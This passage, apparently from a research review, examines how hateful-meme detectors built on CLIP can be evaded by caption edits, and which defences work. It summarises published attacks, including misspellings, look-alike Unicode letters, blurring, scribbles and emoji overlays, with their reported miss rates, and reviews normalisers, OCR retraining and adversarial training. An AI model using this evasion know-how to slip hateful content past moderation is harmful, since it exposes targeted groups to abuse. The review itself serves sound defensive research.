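The contrast is sharper for MemeBLIP2. Its last two rows have the same AUROC, 0.768, and their accuracies differ by only three points. Yet it missed an estimated 23% of hateful memes in one condition and 39% in the other, which had the higher accuracy. Someone trying to post hateful memes would much prefer the condition with more misses, but a platform operator would learn almost nothing about the difference from accuracy and AUROC.

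### Does MemeCLIP rely mainly on the caption?

Tong and colleagues tested whether MemeCLIP relies more on the caption or the image by leaving one embedding out of the fusion step. Its accuracy was 0.589 with only the caption embedding and 0.485 with only the image embedding. They conclude that MemeCLIP gets most of its information from the caption and that corrupting the text is therefore the main danger.

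The image-only result should raise suspicion. PrideMM is almost evenly split between hateful and harmless images, so an accuracy of 0.485 is no better than guessing. But when Shah and colleagues trained a separate classifier on CLIP's image embeddings from the same dataset, it did better than the equivalent text classifier. *MemeTAG* found the same pattern:

| Test on PrideMM | Caption only: accuracy | Caption only: AUROC | Image only: accuracy | Image only: AUROC |
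|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, one embedding left out | 58.9% | – | 48.5% | 48.3 |
| Shah and colleagues, trained separately | 68.6% | 74.5 | 70.0% | 80.5 |
| *MemeTAG*, trained separately | 69.0% | 75.0 | 70.6% | 80.7 |

So the image embedding contains useful information, some of it presumably from the lettering. The problem is probably that MemeCLIP multiplies the image and caption embeddings and its later layers were trained only on the products, so they can't reliably use the information in either embedding alone. For example, if the image embedding has −0.5 in some position and the caption embedding has −0.6, their product is 0.30, and the later layers may have learned to treat a positive number there as a sign of hate. With the image left out, they would receive −0.6 instead and treat it as a sign that the meme is not hateful.

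The two kinds of test also measure different things. Shah and colleagues' classifiers show what a detector could learn from each input, while Tong and colleagues wanted to know what MemeCLIP actually uses. A detector can fail to use information that is available to it, as MOMENTA seems to have done when its caption string was removed. A better test would keep both embeddings but take one from a randomly chosen meme. The products would then resemble the later layers' usual input, and the drop in accuracy would show how much the detector had relied on the replaced input.

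Tong and colleagues also applied the caption edits in the caption-only test, where typos lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, four times as much as in the full test. Back-translation, which had not lowered accuracy when the picture was present, lowered it by 4.1 points. These larger drops would be expected if the picture normally compensates for a damaged caption. But the caption-only version was a poor detector even on unedited captions, so this is only weak evidence.

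### The mathematical argument

Tong and colleagues add a mathematical explanation of why MemeCLIP should be sturdier than MemeBLIP2. At the end of CLIP's training, they argue, small changes to the encoder's weights θ no longer reduce the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx 0$$

They then infer that small changes to the image *I* hardly change the encoder's output:

$$\nabla_I f_\theta(I) \approx 0$$

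The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight θ and is trained to turn 1 into 10, 2 into 20 and so on. Training ends at θ = 10 with a loss of zero, so no small change to θ can reduce the loss. But the output still changes by 10 whenever the input changes by 1. An image encoder whose output hardly depended on the image would give the skunk and the roses nearly the same embedding, and would be useless for matching pictures with text.

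Experiments also contradict the conclusion. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes an attack on a detector of unsafe images. Like MemeCLIP, the detector adds a small classifier to CLIP embeddings. With full access to the detector, the attack reduced its accuracy on unsafe images to 0%.

In MemeBLIP2, a small network called the Q-Former condenses the image features and removes any noise that lies outside the few directions it responds to. Similarly, a network that keeps the first of two numbers and discards the second also discards any noise in the second. Tong and colleagues argue that the Q-Former cannot remove such noise, but their inequality would require some of the noise in the second number to remain.

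They also attribute MemeCLIP's robustness to a trainable image encoder, although Shah and colleagues froze both of MemeCLIP's encoders. The argument concerns only image noise, so it could not explain how either detector responds to edited caption text.

### A student project and some near misses

*Detecting Hateful Memes* (Low, 2025) describes a Georgia Tech course project that trained CLIP and several other models on the Hateful Memes data. The team attacked a version of CLIP that concatenates the image and text embeddings. They altered the pictures using CLIP's public encoder and replaced characters in the text with unusual Unicode ones. The combined attack succeeded 18.44% of the time and lowered the AUROC by 10.2%. Changing the picture generally did more damage than changing the text, and placing emojis over the picture was surprisingly effective for such a simple method.

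The team's 18% success rate is far below the 73% that Evtimov and colleagues reached with a combined attack, but the team guided its image attack with CLIP alone, while Evtimov and colleagues trained their own hate detector to guide theirs. Low doesn't specify whether the team redrew the captions or ran OCR again. If they changed only the string, the result has the same weakness as Tong and colleagues' and may overstate how well Unicode replacements would work on a platform, where OCR would undo many of them.

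In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 memes to test models for specific weaknesses, and several of the 25 categories involve disguised text. Their results don't show whether disguised text evades CLIP-based classifiers, because they tested only large models that generate text. They also varied the group each meme targets rather than the spelling, so the collection doesn't pair each disguised caption with a plain version of the same meme.

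*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) reuses Aggarwal and colleagues' heavy speckle on whole pictures, rather than editing the captions, and reports 75.54% accuracy. *MemeTAG* (2026) lists small changes to the overlaid text among its possible sources of error but does not measure their effect.

Wang and colleagues used the closest method, running OCR on altered pictures in their backdoor tests, but those tests don't show how an ordinary detector responds to an edited caption.

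### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have redrawn edited captions on memes, run OCR on the new pictures and reported the miss rate of a CLIP-based detector. The existing experiments cover only part of what such a study would need:

| | Original string | Edited string |
|---|---|---|
| Original lettering | baseline | Evtimov and colleagues; Tong and colleagues |
| Edited lettering | untested | tested only on older detectors, by Aggarwal and colleagues |

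The bottom right cell is what a platform would face if the string comes from OCR. The bottom left cell can't occur on a platform if OCR reads the new lettering correctly, but it would show how much the pixel path contributes. If editing only the string lowers the score by two points, editing only the lettering lowers it by two, and editing both lowers it by fifteen, then the detector could largely rely on either copy of the caption when the other was edited. If editing both also lowers the score by about two points, the detector probably wasn't using the edited words much.

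The result is hard to predict from Tong and colleagues' figures. A misspelling that survives OCR would reach both encoders, so it would probably lower performance by more than the 2.2 points they measured. If OCR corrected a look-alike letter, the string would stay the same, so the edit would do less harm than changing the string directly.

The practical obstacles are modest. Two of the older meme systems already find and erase captions automatically, which is the first step in redrawing them. The Hateful Memes test set has about 500 hateful memes, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The main expense would be readers to judge whether the edited memes keep their meaning. Evtimov and colleagues assume that small edits preserve it, and Aggarwal and colleagues rely on their own judgement. For an edit like the one that turned "fight" into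 "scrap" in Tong and colleagues' example, only readers can settle whether the meme still carries the same message.

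## Do the detectors judge the combination of words and picture?

Published tests give conflicting results on whether hateful meme detectors rely more on the words or on the picture. A detector could also rely on both without judging how they combine. A detector that judges the combination should change its classification of the skunk meme when roses replace the skunk in the picture, and when the remark about skunks replaces the compliment in the caption. Most studies instead measure how much the words and the picture each contribute to the score, which is easier.

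### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, attributed 83% of a detector's decisions, on average, to the caption. The detector combines RoBERTa and ResNet, without CLIP, and has the same design as one in HateProof, which Aggarwal also led.

The 83% comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the caption and the picture, and the payoff is the hate score. Each input's value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a detector gives the skunk meme a score of 0.2 with both inputs masked, 0.5 with only the caption, 0.3 with only the picture and 0.9 with both. The caption adds 0.3 if it arrives first and 0.6 if it arrives second, and the picture adds 0.1 or 0.4:

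$$\phi_{\text{caption}} = \frac{0.3 + 0.6}{2} = 0.45, \qquad \phi_{\text{picture}} = \frac{0.1 + 0.4}{2} = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the caption's share is 0.45/0.7, or 64%.

Aggarwal and colleagues divided each meme more finely, into the caption's tokens and a similar number of square patches of the picture. A six-token caption, for example, gets nine patches. Trying every subset of pieces would take too long, so they masked random subsets, measured how much each piece changed the score, and summed the results separately for the caption and the picture.

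The share of a detector's score that Shapley values assign to the caption does not show whether the detector judges the combination of words and picture. A detector that adds the scores of the two inputs might give 0.5 to the caption alone, 0.5 to the picture alone and 1 to both together. A detector that responds only to the combination might give 0 to either input alone and 1 to both together. The caption's share is 50% in both cases, because Shapley values split the effect of the combination equally between the inputs.

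The paper's formula also adds positive and negative values together. If "love" lowered the score by 0.3 and "smell" raised it by 0.3, the caption's total would be zero, even though both words had a strong effect.

Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the text's share from 83% to 52% by retraining the detector with machine-written descriptions of the pictures added to the text input. They conclude that the descriptions made the detector rely more on the picture. But the retrained detector's F1 was lower, by 0.02 on average, and it fell from 0.62 to 0.49 on the Hateful Memes data.

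### Swapping the caption or the picture

Swap tests are closer to the question because they check whether the verdict changes. Aggarwal and colleagues started with 100 hateful memes that feature well-known people. To make versions with a new picture, they replaced the person by hand with a comparable figure, for example exchanging Adolf Hitler and Anne Frank. To make versions with a new caption, they used Polyjuice, a program that rewrites sentences so that the meaning changes. These are the detector's macro-F1 scores on the two sets:

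| Training data | New picture, same caption | Same picture, new caption |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Misogynous memes (MAMI) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| COVID-19 memes (HarMeme) | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the detector is highly sensitive to changes in the text but not in the picture. The scores support this mainly for the detector trained on the Hateful Memes data. If each set pairs every hateful meme with its harmless version, a detector that always gave both the same label would get one of each pair right and have a macro-F1 between 0.33 and 0.50. The Hateful Memes detector scored 0.43 on new pictures, which is within that range, and 0.75 on new captions, which is far above it.

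Both of the HarMeme detector's scores are in the range expected if verdicts were unrelated to the captions and pictures, so the detector may have used neither. The MAMI detector's score of 0.17 is too low to fit this explanation, which suggests that either the sets had a different make-up or the detector was systematically wrong.

The picture swaps may also have been hard for this detector to distinguish from the originals. They replace one person with another, and ResNet was built to recognise categories of objects, so its features may be similar for any two portraits. CLIP was trained on text that names people, so a CLIP-based detector might do better, but the study did not test one.

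Aggarwal and colleagues also argue that a detector's ability to work across datasets comes from the words. Across datasets, VisualBERT averaged an F1 of 0.52 and UNITER, another early-fusion model, averaged 0.55. BERT, given only the captions, averaged 0.51. The comparison favours BERT, which had trained on about 107,000 hateful and harmless posts, while each meme detector had trained on at most 10,000 memes. Still, it shows how little these detectors gained from the pictures in an unfamiliar dataset.

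The main evidence that a CLIP-based detector relies on the caption comes from a test in which Tong and colleagues left out one of MemeCLIP's embeddings. This gave the model's later layers inputs they had never received in training.

### Studies that favour the picture

In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) concluded the opposite, that a meme's picture provides more information than its text. They trained groups of VisualBERT models on two datasets. Both contained the same 5,481 harmless memes from Facebook's data. The first also had 3,442 hateful memes with text, taken from the anonymous image board 4chan, while the other had 2,778 hateful 4chan images without text. The AUROC was 0.85 with the first dataset and 0.81 with the second.

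This is weak evidence about reliance on pictures. All the hateful training memes came from 4chan and all the harmless ones from Facebook, so a detector could learn to recognise the source. In the second dataset, it could also learn that an image with a caption is harmless. Such shortcuts would raise the score only if the test memes had the same split. The paper describes the test memes as Facebook's, but the same kind of detector scored only 0.78 when trained on Facebook memes alone. It would be surprising if hateful memes from a different site made better training data, so the test memes may have had the same split after all.

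The small difference between 0.85 and 0.81 also cannot show that pictures are more informative than captions, because the study did not compare a picture-only detector with a caption-only one.

In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) measured how much models rely on the picture and on the caption. They used gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes when an input changes very slightly. They normalised the gradients, added them up separately for the picture and the caption, and averaged the totals over 500 memes. For VisualBERT, the average total was 7.7 for the picture and 3.0 for the caption. For ViLBERT, a similar model, it was 4.1 for the picture and 3.2 for the caption.

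These totals depend heavily on the number of image regions and words. The models received 100 regions of every picture but captions averaging only 14 words. Dividing the totals by these numbers gives VisualBERT about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, which reverses the ranking. Hee and colleagues suggest that the larger number of image features may explain their result.

A gradient also differs from a Shapley value because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. If a score has levelled off near 1, the gradient for the caption is small, even if removing the caption would bring the score down to 0.

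### How the dataset and encoder change the answer

Several papers have trained separate classifiers on CLIP's caption and image embeddings, which avoids the problem of dividing the credit. The latest is Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*. These are the AUROC scores:

| Memes | Study | Caption embedding | Image embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Burbi and colleagues | 63.4 | 81.4 |
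| COVID-19 | Burbi and colleagues | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| COVID-19 | Sharma and Patil | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| LGBTQ+ (PrideMM) | Shah and colleagues | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| LGBTQ+ (PrideMM) | Sharma and Patil | 75.9 | 68.7 |
| MemeCF, hate | Sharma and Patil | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| MemeCF, harm | Sharma and Patil | 72.5 | 79.6 |

The gap between the image and text embeddings depends heavily on the dataset. The image embedding leads by 18 points on the Hateful Memes data, where benign confounders make the caption a poor predictor of hatefulness, but the two are level on the hate memes in MemeCF, a newer collection.

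The PrideMM rows show that the dataset isn't the only cause. Both studies used CLIP on this dataset, and their caption scores nearly agree, but their image scores differ by almost 12 points. The difference could come from the version of CLIP, the data split or the classifier's training. As a result, images appear more informative than captions in one study and less informative in the other. To separate such causes, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. Sharma and Patil's *What Makes Multimodal Meme Classification Reliable?* (2026) is a large controlled study of fusion, encoders and reliance on each input.

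A high score for the image embedding doesn't show that a detector relies on the picture, because CLIP's image encoder can recognize the caption's text. Shapley values for a CLIP-based detector would have the same problem, since image patches containing lettering would count towards the image's share.

Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari (2026), in *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026*, tried to separate the two by blurring the captions out of Nepali memes. They used CLIP for the images and BGE-M3, a multilingual model, for the captions:

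| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption as text | 72.4% | 0.646 |
| Image with its caption | 67.9% | 0.595 |
| Image with the caption blurred out | 63.4% | 0.554 |
| Both inputs, caption left on the image | 70.1% | 0.683 |
| Both inputs, caption blurred out of the image | 70.1% | 0.644 |

Blurring out the lettering lowered the image-only classifier's accuracy by 4.5 points. All the accuracies in this table match whole numbers of memes out of 134, so the drop is probably from 91 correct verdicts to 85. Blurring also destroys the parts of the picture near the letters. When the classifier had both image and text, its accuracy didn't change, although its macro-F1 fell.

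The choice of encoder probably explains much of the images' weak results. CLIP was trained mostly on English-language web pages, so it is poorly suited to reading Nepali, which uses the Devanagari script, or recognising Nepali cultural references. Wagle and colleagues used an encoder trained on many languages for the captions, which gave the captions an advantage. The same comparison on English memes could easily favour the images.

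A detector's design can also affect how much it relies on text. Breiteneder and colleagues argue that their detector depends less on text because it passes both the text and image embeddings through the same layers. The 83% describes one older design under one measure, and no single percentage applies to hateful meme detectors in general.

### When the meaning changes but the verdict doesn't

A detector can also fail by giving the same classification after an edit changes a meme's meaning. In an example from Hee and colleagues, VisualBERT flagged a harmless meme about the popularity of goat meat in Islamic countries as hateful. Their word-level analysis suggests that the word "Islamic" was a likely cause. If one word determines the classification, rewriting the rest of the caption may have no effect.

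CLIP-based detectors also have trouble judging words and picture together. Mei and colleagues' 2023 paper on retrieval-guided training shows a hateful meme from Facebook's data with its two benign confounders. Hate-CLIPper classified all three as harmless, so it was right about the confounders only because it didn't distinguish them from the hateful meme.

They attribute such errors to Hate-CLIPper's fused embeddings. A hateful meme and its confounder share either the picture or the caption, so their fused embeddings are close together. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only

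$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

apart. If a single layer of weights follows, the difference between their scores, before the squashing function, is at most 0.14 times the length of the weight vector. To move a meme from a score of 0.27 to 0.73, that difference has to be 2, so the weight vector must have a length of at least 14. But large weights also magnify the effect of a misspelling that happens to move the embedding in the same direction. It is safer to move the hateful meme and the confounder further apart.

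### Retrieval-guided training

RGCL, the method Mei and colleagues propose, does this during training. It keeps CLIP frozen and trains a few layers after Hate-CLIPper's fusion step. After each pass through the training data, it stores the current embedding of every training meme. Then, for each meme (the anchor), it looks up the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar meme with the opposite label. The opposite-label meme, called a hard negative, is often one of the anchor's confounders. Other opposite-label memes in the same training batch serve as further negatives.

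Training reduces the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_k e^{s_k^-}}$$

where $s^+$ is the anchor's cosine similarity to the same-label meme and each $s_k^-$ its similarity to one of the negatives. The usual loss for the hateful-or-harmless verdict is added to this one.

For example, suppose the skunk meme has a similarity of 0.9 to another hateful meme, 0.95 to its version with roses, and 0.1 and 0 to two unrelated harmless memes. The loss is 1.07. If training lowers the similarity to the roses version to −0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.74. Lowering the similarity to one of the unrelated memes by the same amount would reduce the loss much less, because $e^{0.95}$ is more than twice as large as $e^{0.1}$. Training therefore concentrates on the memes that the detector is most likely to confuse.

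Contrastive training depends on the choice of negatives. Lippe and colleagues tried it in 2020 with randomly drawn negatives, and according to Mei and colleagues, this made the detector worse. Lippe's group did improve the detector by showing it the confounders more often during ordinary training.

RGCL raised Hate-CLIPper's AUROC on the Hateful Memes data from 85.5 to 87.0 and its accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. Leaving out the retrieved same-label memes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The overall gain fits the explanation that confounders were too close together, but it doesn't by itself show that the additional correct classifications were on confounders.

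A detector can also use the stored embeddings to classify by voting. It finds the *K* training memes nearest to a new one, adds the similarity of each hateful neighbour, subtracts the similarity of each harmless one, and applies the squashing function to the total. If two hateful neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one has 0.85, the total is 0.85 and the score is 0.70.

Voting works well only if memes with the same label are near each other, so it tests the embeddings more directly than the ordinary classifier does. Accuracy by voting rose from 73.3% without RGCL to 78.3% with it, a larger gain than with the ordinary classifier. An operator can also add newly labelled memes to the store without retraining. When Mei and colleagues trained on COVID-19 memes and then voted with neighbours from the Hateful Memes training set, the AUROC was poor both with RGCL (66.6) and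 without it (54.4, close to chance).

These results don't show how RGCL affects evasion. The same-label memes it retrieves are not edited copies of the anchor, so nothing in the loss keeps a misspelled skunk caption close to the original. Training the detector to separate memes that differ only slightly could even make it more sensitive to misspellings.

### Marking the decisive cue: MemeCF and MemePIVOT

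With MemeCF, Sharma and Patil tried to record which detail of each meme decides its label. The dataset contains 9,895 memes from six earlier collections, including Hateful Memes and PrideMM. Of these memes, 3,289 are for detecting hate and the rest are for detecting harm or sarcasm. Each meme has a tag showing whether the detail that would change its label is in the text, the image or both, along with a written reason. Language models screened the candidates before people reviewed them.

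The skunk meme would presumably be marked "both", since changing either the picture or the caption makes it harmless. Such marks could show whether a detector fails mainly on cues in the text, in the picture or in their combination. Sharma and Patil use them only to analyse the dataset, and leave using them for training and evaluation to future work.

Their detector, MemePIVOT, looks for decisive details by matching individual words to patches of the image. It keeps CLIP frozen and has two branches. The global branch concatenates the usual image and caption embeddings. The local branch takes one vector for each word and one for each patch, and computes a cost for every pairing:

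$$D_{ij} = 1 - q_i \cdot p_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector for word *i* and $p_j$ is the vector for patch *j*, both of length 1, so similar vectors have a low cost. An optimal transport algorithm spreads each word's weight over the patches so that the total cost is low. It can also leave weight unmatched, in what the paper calls a dustbin. Ideally, the weight of "smell" would go to the patches that show the skunk, and most of the weight of "today" to the dustbin. For each word, a small network then receives the word's vector, the average vector of its matched patches, the difference between these two vectors, and the amount of weight left unmatched.

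The word "smell" might otherwise match best with the image patch where it is written, so MemePIVOT locates the lettering and drops patches that are mostly text. It drops them only from the local branch, and only after CLIP has encoded the whole image. The global image embedding still includes the caption, and the remaining patches may too, since CLIP's encoder mixes information between patches in every layer. This is a much milder step than painting over the caption before encoding, and the caption can still reach the classifier through the image if OCR misreads the words.

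Each branch then produces an amount of evidence for each verdict, and the total determines how certain the branch is. With evidence $e_1$ for "hateful" and $e_2$ for "harmless", the probability of "hateful" and the uncertainty are

$$p = \frac{e_1 + 1}{e_1 + e_2 + 2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{e_1 + e_2 + 2}$$

Evidence of 8 and 0 gives a probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while evidence of 0.5 and 0 gives a probability of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.8. The final layers receive the evidence and uncertainty from both branches, along with the squared difference between their probabilities. They can therefore learn to give more weight to the more certain branch when the two probabilities differ.

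On the hate memes in MemeCF, MemePIVOT had an AUROC of 78.2 and Hate-CLIPper had 76.9, with almost the same accuracy (71.4% and 71.1%). On COVID-19 memes, the full MemePIVOT design reached 88.0% accuracy, up from 84.6% with the global branch alone. Adding only the local branch raised accuracy by 1.3 points and slightly lowered the AUROC. Much of the gain therefore depended on how the branches were combined and trained.

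These scores don't establish that the matching finds the right details. Sharma and Patil trained four detectors on PrideMM and tested them on the Hateful Memes data. MemePIVOT did best, with an AUROC of only 62.9, while ISSUES scored 60.2 and MemeCLIP 59.9. The datasets' different topics explain part of the drop, but a general ability to judge how words and pictures combine should have carried over better.

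### Two edits of the same size

A detector should ignore edits that preserve a meme's meaning and respond to edits that change it. The difficulty is that both kinds can be the same size. These are some captions for the skunk picture, with the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the original to each one, ignoring capitals:

| Caption over the skunk | Characters changed | Still the same insult? |
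|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | 0 | yes |
| "Love the way you smelll today" | 1 | yes |
| "Love the way you spell today" | 1 | no |
| "I love how you smell today" | 7 | yes |

A detector whose output stays the same after every one-character change will wrongly flag the compliment about spelling, but if its output changes every time, a doubled letter can evade it. Raising the limit to seven character changes to cover the paraphrase would include many more captions with different meanings.

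Embedding distance is not a reliable replacement. CLIP's text encoder would probably split "smelll" into fragments but keep "spell" whole, so the misspelling could easily move the embedding further than the change of meaning does. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) tests models on this kind of problem. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) describes each item as an image with two correct descriptions in different words and a wrong description whose wording is closer to one of the correct ones. Vision-language models did much worse than people, and text-only models also consistently failed to separate meaning from wording.

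Even a perfect text encoder could not solve the problem, because the effect of an edit depends on the picture. Suppose someone changes "Love the way you smell today" to "Love the way you look today". Both captions are insults when the picture shows an overflowing rubbish bin. When it shows a corpse flower, which is striking but stinks, the first caption is an insult and the second could be a compliment. The text encoder doesn't receive the picture, so the distance between the two caption embeddings is the same in both cases, and no limit on that distance can be right for both pictures.

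Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a general account of this conflict. A sensitivity failure is a small change that preserves the true label but alters the model's answer. An invariance failure is a small change that alters the true label but not the model's answer. They call a distance *d* aligned with human judgement if

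$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

whenever $x$ and $x_1$ have the same true label and $x_2$ has a different one. Edit distance fails this for the skunk caption, since the paraphrase is seven characters away and the compliment about spelling only one. With a distance like this, any fixed limit on the changes a model should ignore leaves it open to at least one of the two failures.

They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could classify every other meme correctly by checking whether that meme was closer to a single known hateful meme or a single known harmless one.

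The definition is stricter than an operator needs. It requires the skunk meme to be closer to every other hateful meme, whatever its subject, than to the same meme with roses. To handle edits, the distance only has to rank edited versions of the same meme correctly. That still requires deciding whether "spell" removes the insult, which is the judgement the detector is supposed to make.

Their experiments show that making a model ignore larger changes can do harm. They altered images of handwritten digits just enough for people to read a different digit, for example by changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. On one such set, an undefended model agreed with the new human labels 80% of the time, while models trained or designed to resist small changes agreed only 27 to 58% of the time. Another model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under changes up to a given size. It agreed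 with people on only 12% of 50 images that one researcher altered by hand within that limit. The guarantee was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of that size never alter the digit.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same conflict in text. Their main test task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To find what they call fickle failures, they searched for synonym replacements that changed the model's answer. To find obstinate failures, they replaced a word with its antonym and checked whether the answer stayed the same. When they changed "employers" to "employee", for instance, one model was still 99.5% confident that the second sentence followed.

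They then trained the models with random synonym replacements, a standard way to make a model less sensitive to wording:

| Model and training | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, synonym replacements | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, synonym replacements | 10.0% | 67.2% |
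| RoBERTa, balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

After synonym training, both models changed their answers much less often when a word was replaced with a synonym, but they more often kept the same answer when a word was replaced with an antonym. The percentages are approximate, since some synonyms change a sentence's meaning and some antonyms don't change the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, replacing "race" with its synonym "competition" makes nonsense of "the whole race of human kind".

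The balanced training in the table resembles RGCL, but unlike RGCL, it moves each sentence's embedding closer to a version with synonyms and further from a version with an antonym. Both kinds of failure were less common than with ordinary training, and accuracy on unedited sentences stayed within half a point or rose slightly. The balanced models still failed on synonyms more than twice as often as models trained on synonyms alone.

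## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they work?

A defence against caption edits can repair the caption before CLIP encodes it, train the detector on altered memes, or correct the embedding afterwards. Both Aggarwal and colleagues and Tong and colleagues measured the damage from such edits and tested defences, but neither group tested them on a detector that uses both of CLIP's encoders. Much of the other evidence comes from text-only classifiers, and some of the edits used to test them can't occur on a meme.

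### Reading the letters more reliably

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms for *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*. Annotators judged 240 of them to be toxic and altered to get past moderation. The most common method was scribbling over the letters (46%), followed by right-to-left text and blurring (15% each). The study covered images of text, such as screenshots, so a classifier needed only the words to detect toxicity.

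The researchers applied 21 such alterations to toxic texts that a system had already flagged, and counted how many then escaped detection. When the text was in a handwriting-style font, Google's commercial service missed 2% of abusive texts, while a combination of Tesseract and a BERT classifier missed all of them. Changing the font doesn't change the words, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in OCR rather than in how the two systems classify text. When the text was blurred, Google's service missed 90% and the Tesseract-BERT combination missed 100%.

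One defence was to retrain the Tesseract system on 1,000 altered texts that had evaded detection. Tesseract was trained on the correct wording for each image, and BERT was trained on the text with the label "toxic".

| Alteration | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting-style font | 100% | 10% |
| Scribbles | 76% | 16% |
| Blur | 100% | 24% |
| Harmless text added around the message | 100% | 28% |

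The drop is large, but the training and test sets contained the same types of alteration, so a new type might still evade detection. Every added example was toxic, so BERT could have learned to treat garbled text as a sign of abuse. That would lower these percentages but also make it flag harmless posts that OCR had misread. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts, but they don't report the false alarm rate on altered harmless ones.

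*MemeTrace* (2026), a system for tracing where memes come from, extracts text with EasyOCR, then uses GPT-4o to correct errors and remove watermarks. This might restore a missing "you", but a model biased towards ordinary sentences may also turn an unusual caption into a common one. The system isn't meant to resist evasion, and its description gives no evidence of whether it does.

### Correcting the spelling

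Even perfect OCR returns "smelll" if the caption is spelled that way. A normaliser is meant to restore the usual spelling before the string reaches the text encoder. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, built one from fixed rules. It removes invisible characters and punctuation inside words, replaces look-alike Unicode letters with ordinary ones, and restores common toxic words partly hidden by asterisks. On HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests, the gains for edits that the rules cover ranged from 6 points for added punctuation to 49 for invisible characters.

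The normaliser works best on edits that matter least for memes. The last column of this table is an inference from how OCR works, not a test result:

| Edit | Does the normaliser undo it? | Would it reach the text path from a drawn caption? |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | yes | no |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | yes | rarely |
| Punctuation inside words | mostly | if OCR picks it up |
| Digits or symbols for letters | often not | often |
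| Typos | no | yes |
| Merged or split words | no | yes |

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report in *Baszta* that a step to undo disguised spellings reduced verdict changes in a Polish text classifier by two-thirds and raised its macro-F1 on the disguised texts by 6.9 points.

A spelling corrector can fix typos, but it has to guess the intended word. If OCR returns "Love the way you sbell today", changing one letter gives "smell", "spell" or "shell". The rest of the sentence makes "shell" unlikely but fits both "smell" and "spell". The skunk in the picture would show that "smell" is the intended word, but an ordinary corrector receives only the text.

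Correction can also remove information. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) describes a test on hateful tweets that treated every word outside a reference list as an error and replaced it with a listed word. This rule would also replace new slang, unfamiliar names and some code words. Simpler rules can damage text too. MemeCLIP's cleaning step deletes symbols, so "$mell" would become "mell". A rule that changed every "$" to "s" would garble prices.

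*NoisyHate* (2023) tested spelling correctors, including Google's "Did you mean?" suggestions, on human-written misspellings from toxic posts, and called for better tools. The scoring may be slightly harsh, because a corrector that changed "Stupiid" to "Stupid" could be marked wrong for the capital letter.

### Training on altered memes

Aggarwal and colleagues tried two ways of making UNITER, one of their three detectors, less sensitive to alterations. One is contrastive learning, in which a program makes an altered copy of every training meme. It blurs, speckles, mirrors, recolours or greys the picture, and adds random capitals, look-alike characters or typos to the caption. The loss has the same form as CLIP's training loss, with a meme and its altered copy in place of a matching image and text. With τ at 0.5, if the copy has a similarity of 0.6 to the original and two other memes have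 0.2, the loss is 0.64. Raising the copy's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.40. Unlike the retrieval-guided training of Mei and colleagues, this loss pushes the original away from every other meme in the batch, including hateful ones when the original is hateful.

The other method, VILLA, leaves the memes unaltered and adds a little noise δ to their features. In each case, it disturbs either the image features *v* or the text features *t*, and trains the detector to give the correct label *y* anyway. The added losses are

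$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(v + \delta,\, t),\, y\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}\big(f(v,\, t + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The noise can move the features in any direction, so nobody has to list possible edits in advance. But it moves them only slightly, while a misspelling can replace one token with three and an OCR error can remove a whole word.

The researchers also averaged the probabilities from the two methods. This table gives the resulting change in UNITER's macro-F1 on altered memes, in points:

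| Alteration | Hateful Memes | Misogynous memes (MAMI) | COVID-19 memes (HarMeme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny "LOVE" added | +6.4 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Caption blurred | +4.8 | −1.1 | +3.5 |
| Speckle on the caption | +4.4 | −2.1 | +2.6 |
| Heavy speckle everywhere | +1.9 | −2.4 | +3.7 |
| Newsprint effect everywhere | −0.3 | −4.9 | −2.1 |
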